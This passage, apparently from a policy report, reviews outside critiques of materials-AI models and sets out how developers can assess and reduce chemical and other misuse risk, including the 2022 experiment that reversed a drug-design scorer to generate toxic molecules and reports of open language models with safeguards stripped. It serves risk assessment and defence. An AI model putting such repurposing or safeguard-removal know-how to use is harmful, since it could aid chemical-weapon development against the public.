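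Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, tested five potentials on pure elements. Most were accurate for transition metals such as iron. On alkali metals such as lithium and sodium, MatterSim and MACE-OMAT-0 did worse than a MACE model trained on different data. Someone modelling a lithium-metal electrode wouldn't learn this from the scores on a general ranking.

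Outsiders have also built tools that flag unreliable predictions. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained a small classifier on a potential's embeddings of each atom. It correctly labeled predictions from the potential AIMNet2 as reliable or unreliable 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the usual method of comparing four separately trained models. The classifier was at least 90% confident about roughly a quarter of the molecules and was right about 93% of those. It also worked on a MACE model.

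### Disputes over new materials

Critics have examined the crystals that models propose as well as the models themselves. In November 2023 DeepMind published roughly 380,000 crystals, the most stable of the 2.2 million that GNoME had predicted. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed parts of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found many small variations on known compounds, and many compounds that nobody is likely to use because they contain scarce radioactive elements. They had not yet found anything strikingly new, and they objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown a use for them.

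DeepMind replied that it stood by its paper and that other scientists had already independently made hundreds of the predicted compounds (736, according to the paper). Both sides can be right, because these syntheses show that GNoME can identify compounds that exist, but not that the rest of its list is useful or new in an interesting way.

The second dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the published X-ray measurements and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds in which elements share crystal sites, whereas the predictions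 had given each element its own site. The software that fitted the X-ray patterns had not detected the difference.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project and also worked on the study of weak forces, replied that a human expert could analyse the samples better and that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotic work, since the robots did mix, heat and measure the samples on their own, but it doesn't show that the compounds were new. Di Gianluca and colleagues later found the same kind of disorder in ten of their 34 attempts.

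Microsoft tested MatterGen by asking it for a crystal with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆), and measured 169 gigapascals. Mikkel Juelsholt argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that the product was really a compound known since 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

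When the MatterGen team announced the result, it had said that tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample. It had also published a method for matching ordered and disordered versions of a crystal. These points address the complaint about disorder but not the one about novelty. The measured stiffness was still within 20% of the requested value, though reaching a target with a known compound is less impressive than reaching it with a new one.

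### What the critics needed

| Criticism | What critics used | Would hosted access have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Forces too weak away from rest | Weights and new DFT calculations | Yes, to find the fault, but fine-tuning needs the weights or a service that offers it |
| Wrong vibrations in Orb and eqV2 M | Weights and about 10,000 DFT results | Yes, if the provider allowed that many calculations and let the testers publish |
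| Poor results on new combinations of familiar parts | Weights, because the testers retrained the models | Only if the service offered retraining |
| A warning tool for bad predictions | Embeddings from the model | Only if the service returned them |
| GNoME's crystals | The published list of structures | No access to the model needed |
| The A-Lab's compounds | Published structures and X-ray measurements | No access to the model needed |
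| MatterGen's test compound | The published structure and the training data | No access to the model needed |

A laboratory can therefore keep its model private and still let others check the materials it claims to have found. Critics can use published structures to challenge those claims, as Cheetham and Seshadri did, or published measurements, as Palgrave and Schoop did. To find out whether a model has merely repeated its training data, they need that data but not the weights.

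Scores for a hosted potential may come only from its developer. For example, *Lattice thermal conductivity calculation with PFP* describes Preferred Networks' test of its own PFP on the conductivity task, and non-subscribers cannot check the figures.

### Outside users compared with partners

Outside users can test a model on far more materials than a partner would. Loew and colleagues checked about 10,000, while the national laboratory that worked with Microsoft on battery electrolytes tried to make four. But nearly all the tests of potentials described here compare a model with DFT, so unlike a partner's measurements, such as those of the battery electrolyte, they can't show where DFT itself is wrong about a real material.

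Outsiders can also publish unfavorable results without asking anyone, while a partner may need permission or have its own reasons not to publish. Outsiders are not always neutral, since several of the testers above also build potentials. This matters less when they publish their method, because the developer can repeat the test and challenge it, as Orbital did.

A developer with limited money should spend its partnership budget on syntheses and measurements, which outside users rarely provide. Those users will test the model against density functional theory (DFT) calculations at their own expense once they have the weights.

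### What feedback costs

Users send questions as well as bug reports, and answering them takes time. If 500 users each ask one question a year and each answer takes two hours, that is 1,000 hours, or more than half of a full-time job. Meta's licence says that it has no duty to support UMA, though it invites users to post problems on a public list. Each additional version of a model also adds work. Orbital published eight versions of Orb v3, one for each combination of two ways of predicting forces, two limits on neighbouring atoms and two training sets.

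Rankings can also distort what developers build. Riebesell and colleagues warn that their ranking favours accurate energies, so tuning a model to it may make the model worse for general use. Preferred Networks mentions concerns that many potentials overfit to the ranking. Orbital trained some versions of Orb v3 on older data to compare them on existing tests, including Matbench Discovery, and advises users to choose the other versions.

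Adding a harder test helps only for a while. The current leading model's training data includes calculated vibration frequencies from the MDR collection, which Loew and colleagues used for their test. This may well make the model better at predicting vibrations, but the crystals it was trained on can no longer serve as an unseen test.

Many users never report anything. A company that finds a fault may not want to reveal which material it was studying, and it can switch to another potential instead. Hugging Face showed 51 downloads of UMA in one month and one public fine-tuned version, but these figures probably miss most of the use inside companies. Published criticism therefore comes mainly from academics and concerns properties that are easy to calculate, and a lack of complaints from industry is weak evidence that a model works well there.

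### Getting faults reported

Before release, developers can catch the faults that are easiest to test for. They can check that two distant copies of a molecule have twice the energy of one, that rotating a structure leaves its energy unchanged, and that energy doesn't drift during a long simulation. They can also calculate vibrations for a few hundred crystals. If they publish these tests with the model, users can run them on their own materials and report failures in a standard form.

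A good user report includes the model version, the structure, the predicted value, the reference value and the DFT settings behind the reference. The settings matter because different versions of DFT disagree. Loew and colleagues recalculated their whole collection of crystals because the original results used a different version of DFT from the one behind the models' training data. Without that step, they could have mistaken a difference between two DFT methods for a fault in a model.

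Companies need a private way to report problems. The developer can ask them to reproduce the fault with a public structure, which keeps the company's own structure secret and gives everyone a test case. The developer's terms should also explicitly allow users to publish comparisons, since a cautious company lawyer may otherwise forbid them.

Some models can help users decide what to report. Every Orb v3 model, for example, estimates the size of its own force errors. Reports of large errors where the model predicted small ones are especially valuable to the developer, because they reveal problems that the model's error estimates miss.

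When somebody finds a fault, the developer should publish a dated notice that names the finder, gives the size of the error and lists the affected uses. Academics have little reason other than credit to spend time on someone else's bug. The developer should also keep the faulty version available, as Meta does, so that others can repeat earlier work.

Claims of new materials need a different check. Before announcing a compound, the developer can search for known versions in which elements share sites, and ask an independent crystallographer to examine the X-ray data. The crystallographer needs only the structure and the measurements, so the developer can get this review even if it never releases the model.

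## Assessing whether a model could help someone do harm

Anyone who can download a model to test it can also use it for purposes its developer would never accept. The danger is slight for most materials models, but for some chemistry models it is serious enough to determine how the model is released. To judge the danger, a developer can name the harm, list the steps from an idea to that harm, identify which steps the model makes easier, compare the model with the tools people already have, and estimate how much the release would add to the danger.

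Marginal risk is the usual name for the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge.

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the chance of an attack or accident multiplied by how bad it would be. A dangerous model can still carry little marginal risk if a free program already does the same thing.

The approach comes from the debate over general-purpose AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists as six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then works out the risk that exists without open models and the defences that exist without them. The assessor then gives evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend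 against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

The marginal risk of open models can differ greatly between harms. The 2024 paper judged it low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images. Nobody can recall published weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine the size of the risk.

### From an idea to a harm

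An assessment should specify who might cause the harm, what they would do and whom it would hurt, because "misuse" alone is too vague to assess. A small group with some chemistry training that wants to poison people might gain a lot from a tool that explains basic steps, while a government with factories and experienced chemists may need no help from a published model. The assessment should also cover accidents, since a student who trusts a synthesis route planned by a model may not notice that one of the reactions gives off a dangerous gas.

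For a toxic chemical, the path from idea to harm has roughly these stages:

| Stage | What makes it hard | AI tools that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a substance | Knowing which molecules have the effect | Toxicity predictors, generative models |
| Planning how to make it | Chemical training and experience | Synthesis planners, language models |
| Getting ingredients and equipment | Legal controls, suppliers' checks, cost | Planners, if they find routes with other ingredients |
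| Making it | Hands-on skill, failed reactions, danger to the maker | Automated laboratories, language models |
| Making enough of it | Reactions that behave differently at larger scale | Tools that optimise reaction conditions |
| Keeping and using it | Practical problems of storage and handling, risk of discovery | Few specialised tools |

Most models affect only one or two of these stages. The developer should write down which ones, and what the person named in the threat would still need to complete the others.

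### The 2022 experiment

The best-known evidence concerns whether a model could help someone choose a harmful substance. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, decided to find out whether someone could misuse their drug-design software. Urbina and colleagues published the results in 2022.

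The software combines a generative model, which proposes molecules, with property predictors that score them. Normally a molecule gains points for a useful predicted effect and loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also earned points.

In less than six hours, on a computer from 2015, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons. The predictors rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than a known nerve agent.

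The team didn't make any of these molecules or check whether anyone could make them. It also didn't test any of the predictions, and it stopped before narrowing down the list. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

The experiment shows that a company can make a tool designed to avoid toxic molecules search for them instead by changing how it scores molecules, without special hardware. It doesn't show how many of the 40,000 molecules are as toxic as predicted. The known weapons on the list are only weak evidence that the predictors work, because the team had steered the search towards similar molecules. A list this long is also hard to use, because a laboratory that made and tested one candidate a day would need about 110 years to get through it.

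### Whether design is the hard part

Von Csefalvay (2022) responded soon afterwards in *A different shade of grey*, agreeing that anyone in the field could reverse such a model but calling it very unlikely that an AI-designed chemical weapon would ever become a real threat. The necessary tools had existed for a long time without leading to one. Predicting a molecule's effect does not show whether anyone can make it at a reasonable cost, and many promising drugs have failed because nobody could. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements besides toxicity. Existing weapons are deadly enough that an attacker has little reason to invent another.

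Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She also said that regulation could be premature without better evidence.

A simple formula shows why the objection matters:

Chance of success = chance of choosing a workable substance × chance of completing every later stage

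Suppose a group has a 95% chance of choosing a workable substance, because chemists have already described several, and a 1% chance of completing everything after that. Its overall chance of success is 0.95%. A perfect design tool would raise this only to 1%, whereas a tool that doubled the chance of completing the later stages would raise it to 1.9%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if the objection is right and attackers already have substances to choose from, the developer of a design tool has less reason to worry than the developer of a tool that helps with the later stages.

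The objection has limits. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating candidates quickly could still help someone make a weapon faster. The formula also leaves out the number of people who try, which could rise if the work looks easier. Von Csefalvay accepted that attackers would value a substance they could make without controlled ingredients, but said the models of 2022 didn't help with this. Synthesis planners might help, and they have improved since then.

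### What the OPCW's experts found

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. In 2025, 15 experts from 14 countries studied AI for the OPCW, which published their findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

The group explains that making highly toxic chemicals has historically required long practical experience, along with ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. Synthesis planners can now help find a route, choose the chemicals for each step and improve the reaction conditions. The group concludes that they can lower the technical barriers to planning and save time. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who uses their planners, and anyone can install an open-source planner on their own computer. The group also thinks planners could find routes that avoid controlled chemicals,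 and it wants the OPCW to look for such routes first.

The group concludes from the 2022 experiment that someone could use toxicity predictors to look for harmful molecules instead of discarding them. A computer search leaves none of the traces of laboratory work, such as purchases of chemicals, so the authorities may miss it. The group adds that public tools could let people with little formal training in chemistry run such searches.

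Remote laboratories could change who carries out the physical work. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots handle the materials. The group cites a count of 15 organisations that offer this. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Someone who combined a planner with a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule made without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity.

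The provider of a cloud laboratory receives the customer's instructions, handles the chemicals and can keep records of both. Using a cloud laboratory may therefore be riskier for an attacker than using a private one, provided that the provider's staff or software check what customers order.

The group's broadest concern is that chemistry requires less and less hands-on skill. Learning to rescue a failed reaction used to take years of practice, which limited who could do dangerous chemistry. Software now helps choose the route, the conditions and the next experiment.

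The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) describes a presentation by On Demand Pharmaceuticals, a company that makes medicines close to the patients who need them. Its system can guide people without expert training through a chemical synthesis or the preparation of a medicine. In a six-month pilot project, the company delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. The experts at the meeting discussed whether this kind of guidance could be misused, and noted that someone with expertise still has to design the process first. The system therefore reduces the skill needed to follow a procedure, but not the skill needed to create one.

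At the same meeting in September 2025, members agreed that automated synthesis was still largely confined to research and development. Making and handling toxic chemicals still required a lot of human work and expertise, which limited the immediate risk. The March 2026 report still places most automated laboratories in advanced research settings, but predicts that they will spread.

These are expert judgements, based mainly on published research and 26 presentations. They give a good idea of whether the risk is rising or falling, but don't measure how large it is. The failures described earlier, with molecules for metal-organic frameworks and recipes for chip materials, are also a reason for caution about how well planners work. But those failures involved unusual molecules and crystals, and planners may do much better with ordinary organic molecules because they have far more recorded reactions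 to learn from.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

The model should be compared with the resources that the person in the threat description could actually use, which may include free software, published papers, commercial services and general-purpose language models. An expensive planner that a drug company runs on its own computers doesn't belong in the comparison if the threat is a small group that can't get an account.

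*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It points out that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with these existing sources. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, reveals little about added risk until people with a search engine and the existing tools have taken the same test.

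A developer of a synthesis planner could use harmless molecules to measure how much the planner helps. Two similar groups of chemists would plan routes to the same unfamiliar but safe targets, one group with existing tools and the other with the new planner as well. Independent chemists would then judge whether the routes would work, without knowing which group had written them. If they judged that 30% of the first group's routes would work and 45% of the second's, the planner would have added 15 percentage points to the success rate at the planning stage. This would be much better evidence than the developer's guess, although the test doesn't cover the later stages, and routes to safe molecules may be easier or harder to plan than routes to dangerous ones.

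An assessment made on release day can go out of date. In general-purpose AI, users can remove a model's protections through further training, and stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if those protections fail. Most materials models have no such protections and never refuse a request. Their risk changes when users fine-tune them on new data or connect them to better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

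Comparing each model only with its latest rival can hide a steady increase in capability. Suppose ten developers each release a planner that is 10% better than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the last planner is 2.6 times as good as the one available before the first release. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with the tools available at some fixed date, such as two years earlier.

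The estimate should also include help to defenders. The OPCW's experts want the organisation to use toxicity predictors and planners to anticipate new threats, and models that predict the readings a molecule will produce on laboratory instruments could help inspectors identify an unknown sample. But defenders can often get this help through private access, so it isn't always a reason to publish the weights.

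### Which kinds of model deserve the most concern

This ranking follows from the evidence above. A kind of model ranks higher if it helps with later stages or with several stages, or if it works directly on a harmful property.

| Rank | Kind of model | Stages it can ease | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model that operates planners, predictors or laboratory equipment | Several, including making | Connects the stages and replaces some of the user's skill |
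| 2 | Synthesis planner | Planning, and sometimes getting ingredients | Helps after the choice of substance, where attackers have more trouble |
| 3 | Generative model guided by a toxicity predictor | Choosing | Searches directly for harmful molecules if someone reverses the scoring |
| 4 | Toxicity predictor alone | Choosing | Ranks molecules, but the user has to supply them |
| 5 | Other generative models and property predictors | Usually none directly | The risk depends on the property |
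| 6 | General interatomic potential | Usually none directly | Gives energies and forces, and says nothing about effects on the body |

A particular model may be more or less helpful to someone seeking to do harm than is typical of its kind. A mediocre planner adds almost nothing if better ones are free, while a toxicity predictor trained on private measurements of very poisonous substances could add a great deal. Some models also belong to several kinds. *KnowMol* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model for chemistry that can predict toxicity, generate a molecule from a description and suggest starting materials for a target. These are ordinary research tasks, but a developer who assessed the model only as a "molecular language model" would miss that it covers two stages.

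Interatomic potentials rank low, even though they are among the most powerful models in the field, because nobody can tell whether a molecule is poisonous from the energy and forces they predict. Toxicity depends on how the molecule gets into the body, which proteins it affects and how quickly the body breaks it down. By contrast, the software in the 2022 experiment already gave each molecule a toxicity score, which the team only had to reverse. To search for poisons with a potential, someone would have to add a generative model and a toxicity predictor, which would supply nearly all of the harmful capability.

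A trained chemist could still use a potential to estimate whether a molecule is stable or how easily a reaction happens. Free density functional theory (DFT) programs can already make these estimates, so the potential mainly saves time. But the speedup is large enough to make some searches practical for the first time. A developer should therefore look more closely at a potential trained on many organic reactions than at one for battery salts. Meta reportedly left data out of its OMol25 release for fear that it could be used for weapons.

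Language models come first because they can help untrained people use the other tools. Only a trained person can judge a planner's routes unaided, but a language model can run the planner, check the result with a predictor, explain the route in plain language and suggest why an experiment failed. The OPCW's experts note that AI agents can also pursue a broad goal for long periods and try several approaches in parallel with little guidance.

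How a developer organises such agents can matter as much as the tools the agents use. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probe Before You Edit*, built a system in which language models improve drug molecules step by step. The system first makes small trial changes to see how the molecule's scores respond, and records the lessons for later steps. Both the molecule's predicted binding to its target and its suitability as a drug improved in 52.8% of steps, compared with 28.4% for the best of four earlier systems starting from the same molecules. Releasing only the code that coordinates existing tools may therefore still call for an assessment.

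A user can ask a general-purpose language model to install a simpler published model, such as a planner, and write the code that connects it to other programs. The planner's developer should test what a person can do with the planner and a good public language model together, because many people will use it that way.

Developers can't rely on a language model's safety tests to show how far a person would get with the model and a set of chemistry tools. Most of the chemical tests listed in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, check only whether a model knows dangerous facts or refuses to give them. The article also argues that AI companies have measured biological risks in much more detail than chemical ones, and sometimes use biological tests as a measure of both.

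### Explosives, nuclear materials and military materials

Toxicity tests don't help in judging a model of solid materials, because the dangers are different. Researchers have published much less about AI and these dangers than about AI and toxic chemicals, so the judgements here are based mostly on what the models calculate and what else a harmful project would need.

An interatomic potential comes closest to predicting a harmful property in the case of explosives, since an explosive works by releasing energy quickly and a potential calculates energies. But attackers already know of explosives that work, and their main obstacles are getting the ingredients and surviving the preparation. A slightly more powerful explosive would matter much more to an army than to a small group. General potentials have also been least reliable when atoms are far from their resting positions, as they are to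 an extreme degree in an explosion. Concern should rise sharply if a developer trains a model specifically on explosives or includes explosive performance among the properties users can request.

The greatest obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the nuclear material, which takes large facilities that governments guard and inspect. A model of crystals doesn't remove that obstacle. It might help find metals that withstand radiation or corrosion, but designers of power stations need those too. Microsoft's MatterGen would be of little help because it wasn't trained to generate crystals containing radioactive elements. A model trained on nuclear fuels would need a separate assessment by experts in the field, whom a materials laboratory is unlikely to employ.

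Military materials include armour, heat-resistant alloys for jet engines and coatings that are hard for radar to detect. The people most able to use a model for these purposes work for governments and defence companies, which have their own laboratories and factories. The danger is that a release could help a rival country's armed forces get such materials sooner, and how much it would help depends on what that country already has. China already has leading potentials such as DPA4, so an American laboratory that withheld a general potential would deny China very little. A recipe for making a particular alloy, or measurements of how it performs, would be far more useful to a rival.

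For these materials, a partnership can be riskier than publication. Defence customers, such as those of Periodic Labs, get help with a particular problem from people who know the model well. A developer that keeps its model private should therefore still assess what each partner plans to make.

### What researchers write on conference checklists

Many researchers first encounter the question of misuse on a form. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they describe safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Under the guidelines, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks.

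Two 2026 papers on materials models gave the answer "not applicable". Wang and colleagues, who made smaller versions of existing interatomic potentials, wrote that such models "pose no high risk for misuse". *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (Rincón, González and colleagues, 2026) also answered "not applicable", for a generative model that proposes a crystal structure from a chemical formula. Two papers can't show how common this answer is.

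The conclusion is reasonable in both cases. Wang and colleagues started from potentials that were already public, so their smaller versions mainly save computing time. Users must give the crystal model a formula, so they must already know which elements to combine, and several similar models were available before it.

The reasoning is weaker. Elsewhere on the form, Wang and colleagues say their work has no direct path to harm because nobody could use it for purposes "such as surveillance or disinformation". The checklist's guidelines give those two examples, which suit language models and image generators. The answer doesn't mention chemistry, although one of the potentials the team made smaller is for organic molecules.

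Rincón and colleagues acknowledge that better generative models could speed up the design of "undesirable materials", without naming any, but call the risk limited because someone would still have to make and test the result. The same is true of the 40,000 molecules in the 2022 experiment. Because this argument applies to every design tool, it can't show that a particular one is safe. The argument also depends on synthesis staying difficult, which the OPCW's experts no longer take for granted.

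*Probe Before You Edit* answers "no", and its checklist states that it documents no specific safeguards. The paper also acknowledges that someone could misuse the system to design harmful compounds. This is more candid than "not applicable", but the paper's reasons for calling the risk limited have gaps. The first reason is that the system works only on a target the user chooses, which offers no protection when the user intends harm. The second is that the results are only computer-generated candidates until someone makes them. But the system's scores include an estimate of how easy each molecule is to make, so it slightly lowers that barrier too.

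A better answer could be short. Wang and colleagues could state that the smaller potentials calculate the same quantities as models anyone can already download, that these potentials predict nothing about toxicity, and that the team considered whether faster calculations for organic molecules would make any harmful task practical. A reviewer who knows chemistry could then agree or object.

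## Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

A developer whose model could help someone do harm may still be able to release it with safeguards. Some safeguards change the model, some control who can use it, and some apply to the chemicals and equipment a harmful project would need. The choice depends heavily on whether users will receive the weights, because most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model.

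| Safeguard | Whom it mainly stops | Cost to honest users | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out | People who can't produce the missing data | Poor predictions in that area | The gap, until someone fills it |
| Use policy | Organisations that fear lawsuits or bad publicity | Doubt about whether ordinary work is allowed | The legal duty, with little enforcement |
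| Identity gate | People who won't or can't show who they are | Delay, lost privacy, mistaken refusals | Nothing for copies that users pass on |
| Output filter | Users of the developer's own service | Wrongly blocked requests | Nothing |
| Usage logs | Users who fear discovery | Less secrecy for unpublished work | Nothing |
| Pre-release tests | Nobody directly, but they can stop a release | A later release | Nothing new, since the decision is final |
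| Partner vetting | Unsuitable organisations | Small or unknown groups lose out | Nothing |
| Checks by suppliers and laboratories | People who need materials or equipment | Paperwork and delay | All of it |

### Leaving data out

A model usually predicts badly where it has no training data, so a developer can weaken it in a dangerous area by leaving data out. Albergotti reported that Meta did this with OMol25, omitting data that could help people develop biological or radiological weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Albergotti did not mention chemical weapons.

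Levine and colleagues, who built the OMol25 dataset, describe its limits differently. It covers the first 83 elements, up to bismuth, so it leaves out uranium, plutonium and the other heavy radioactive elements. They list these elements, along with polymers, as gaps in coverage and hope that other scientists' experience will guide future datasets. The missing elements may also have a technical explanation, since a DFT calculation describes electrons with a fixed set of mathematical functions, and the set the team chose supports only elements 1 to 83.

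OMol25 does include promethium, an element whose isotopes are all radioactive. The team had no experimental data on how promethium bonds in metal complexes, so it used the values for samarium, the neighbouring element.

Levine and colleagues mention no exclusion for security reasons when they describe how they chose molecules and proteins. However, while generating about 149,000 molecules similar to those in battery electrolytes, they removed any that had more than one bonding pattern typical of explosives. They gave no reason for this, and may simply have wanted realistic battery molecules. Meta may have left out other data without saying so, but outsiders can't check an undocumented exclusion.

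UMA's other training data partly fill the gap. Wood and colleagues trained the first UMA models on five datasets. The one for inorganic materials, OMat24, covers 89 elements, so at least six must be heavier than bismuth (element 83). The team describes the combined data as covering nearly all of chemistry except the radioactive elements, so these heavier elements are probably rare in it. The team writes only that it reduces the risk of misuse by training on datasets designed for uses that benefit society, but such datasets can still be useful for harmful purposes.

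Other scientists have since filled more of the gap for their own reasons. In March 2026, a group at the University of Osaka presented MACE-Osaka26, an open potential for 97 elements, in *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (Kuroda, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026). The group built it for research on nuclear energy. Many compounds in nuclear fuel and waste are so radioactive and toxic that experiments on them are extremely difficult and expensive, so calculations are especially valuable.

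The group ran DFT calculations on compounds of eight elements that large datasets rarely include, such as americium, curium and radium. It added 59,438 structures to about 2.5 million from public datasets, so the new data made up only about 2.4% of the total. Kuroda and colleagues attribute the earlier gap to scarce heavy-element data.

The new model's accuracy varies by material. For oxides with the same crystal structure as common nuclear fuel, the predicted size of the repeating unit typically differed from DFT by less than 0.02 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For pure elements and simple oxides, the typical error was 0.45 ångströms, and radium, astatine and californium were among the worst. DFT calculations on these elements often don't reach a stable answer, which limited the training data. The group also had too little data to set any aside for testing, so the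 model may do worse on new compounds.

MACE-Osaka26 appeared less than ten months after Meta released OMol25. The Osaka group used none of Meta's data, so Meta's omission probably didn't delay the model. One laboratory's omission gives little protection when other laboratories can calculate the missing data with modest resources and have good reasons to want it. The omission also makes a model less useful for research on nuclear waste or radioactive cancer drugs. None of this shows that MACE-Osaka26 is dangerous, since the main obstacle to a nuclear or radiological weapon is getting the material.

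Leaving data out should work better for measurements that few groups could repeat, such as the toxicity of very poisonous substances. But a toxicity predictor trained without data on the worst poisons may rate one as safe, which could harm people who use the predictor to avoid poisons. Developers of some open biology models have left out data on dangerous viruses. This weakened the models at first, but the effect did not always last after release.

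To check an exclusion, a developer can search the final training set for the excluded material, then test whether the model performs badly on it. The developer needs to repeat both checks for each version because the training data can change. UMA 1.2, for example, added three datasets to the original five.

### Use policies and identity gates

A use policy, such as the list of forbidden uses in Meta's licence, depends on users fearing legal consequences. It gives a company's lawyers a reason to stop a project and the developer grounds to cut off a customer. It is unlikely to deter someone planning a poisoning, because that person already risks prison.

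A ban worded to cover a whole industry makes people with harmless projects hesitate, while a ban on developing or using chemical weapons affects almost no honest users. The narrower ban also gives up little protection, because the people it fails to deter would ignore the broader one too.

Requiring applicants to identify themselves adds some protection if the developer checks their answers. An unchecked form discourages people who don't want to leave a name, and lets the developer refuse applicants from whole countries. To check an answer, the developer has to confirm with the university or company that the applicant works there. If each check takes 15 minutes, 20,000 applications a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions would have the most trouble proving who they are.

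Before relying on an access gate, a developer can ask trusted outsiders to submit applications that ought to fail, and count how many get through. It should also record how many honest applicants it turns away and how long the others wait. Even a strict gate controls only the copies the developer hands out. Under UMA's licence, for example, users may pass the weights on.

### What the OPCW's experts suggest

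The OPCW's expert group lists three measures that could suit companies offering synthesis planners:

- check users' identity, and where appropriate their affiliation and purpose, before giving them access to advanced features
- use filters that detect and block attempts to design banned or especially hazardous chemicals
- run "red-flag" tests before release, to find abilities that could greatly help someone cause serious harm

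The group took these ideas mainly from work on biological design tools and laboratory services, and writes only that similar approaches may be relevant to chemistry. The ideas are reasonable but not yet proven. Only the tests would help with a planner that people run on their own computers, because the other two measures need a provider that controls access.

The group also recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI synthesis tools, with special attention to open-source and commercial platforms that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW would contact the companies, explain the risks and encourage them to add safeguards. The list would also show which companies already check users or filter requests. A public version could help people who want to misuse these tools find the least protected ones, so the OPCW would do better to keep the list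 confidential.

The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI, so it can only persuade developers to add safeguards. It may persuade a company that runs a planner on its own servers even after release, since the company can add a check at any time, but it has to persuade the developers of an open-source planner before they release it. The group therefore also recommends partnerships with AI developers, scientific societies and journals, which can reach researchers while they are still deciding what to publish.

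### Output filters

An output filter checks users' requests to a hosted model and the model's responses. For a synthesis planner, it can compare each requested molecule with lists of banned chemicals and families of related structures. It can also run a toxicity predictor on the molecule before planning starts, and check the ingredients and intermediate products of the finished route.

Some listed chemicals have ordinary uses, such as making plastics, and scientists who develop pesticides or antidotes study molecules that resemble chemical weapons. A filter will therefore block some legitimate work. Because harmful requests are so rare, even a small error rate can block many legitimate ones.

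Suppose that a planner receives 100,000 requests a month and ten of them are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag nine harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones:

Share of flags that are harmful = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a chemist spends ten minutes on each flag, the reviews take about 168 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Without reviews, the developer would have to refuse about 1,000 honest requests a month or let some of the harmful ones through. These figures are invented, but any developer can make the same estimate from a week of real requests.

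For a general interatomic potential, which predicts nothing about toxicity, a filter would mostly obstruct honest simulations.

A developer should test a filter with requests that it ought to block, in a private setting and with expert advice. If the filter blocks every one, a rule of thumb from statistics gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

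After 300 tests without a failure, the filter could still miss about 1% of requests like those tested. The estimate applies only to such requests, so the developer needs new tests when users' behaviour or the model changes.

A filter on the developer's servers does not restrict anyone who has the weights. Developers also train language models to refuse some requests, but this protection has not lasted well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered versions of open language models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

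Researchers are trying to build more durable protections, for example by removing selected knowledge from a trained model or making its safeguards harder to undo. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail when someone tries to defeat them. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them, but a developer deciding on a release today can't rely on them.

### Usage logs

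Logs let a provider notice a pattern that no single request would reveal. The OPCW's experts describe four warning signs:

- requests that involve banned or highly toxic chemicals and have no legitimate purpose
- risky requests that repeat or escalate
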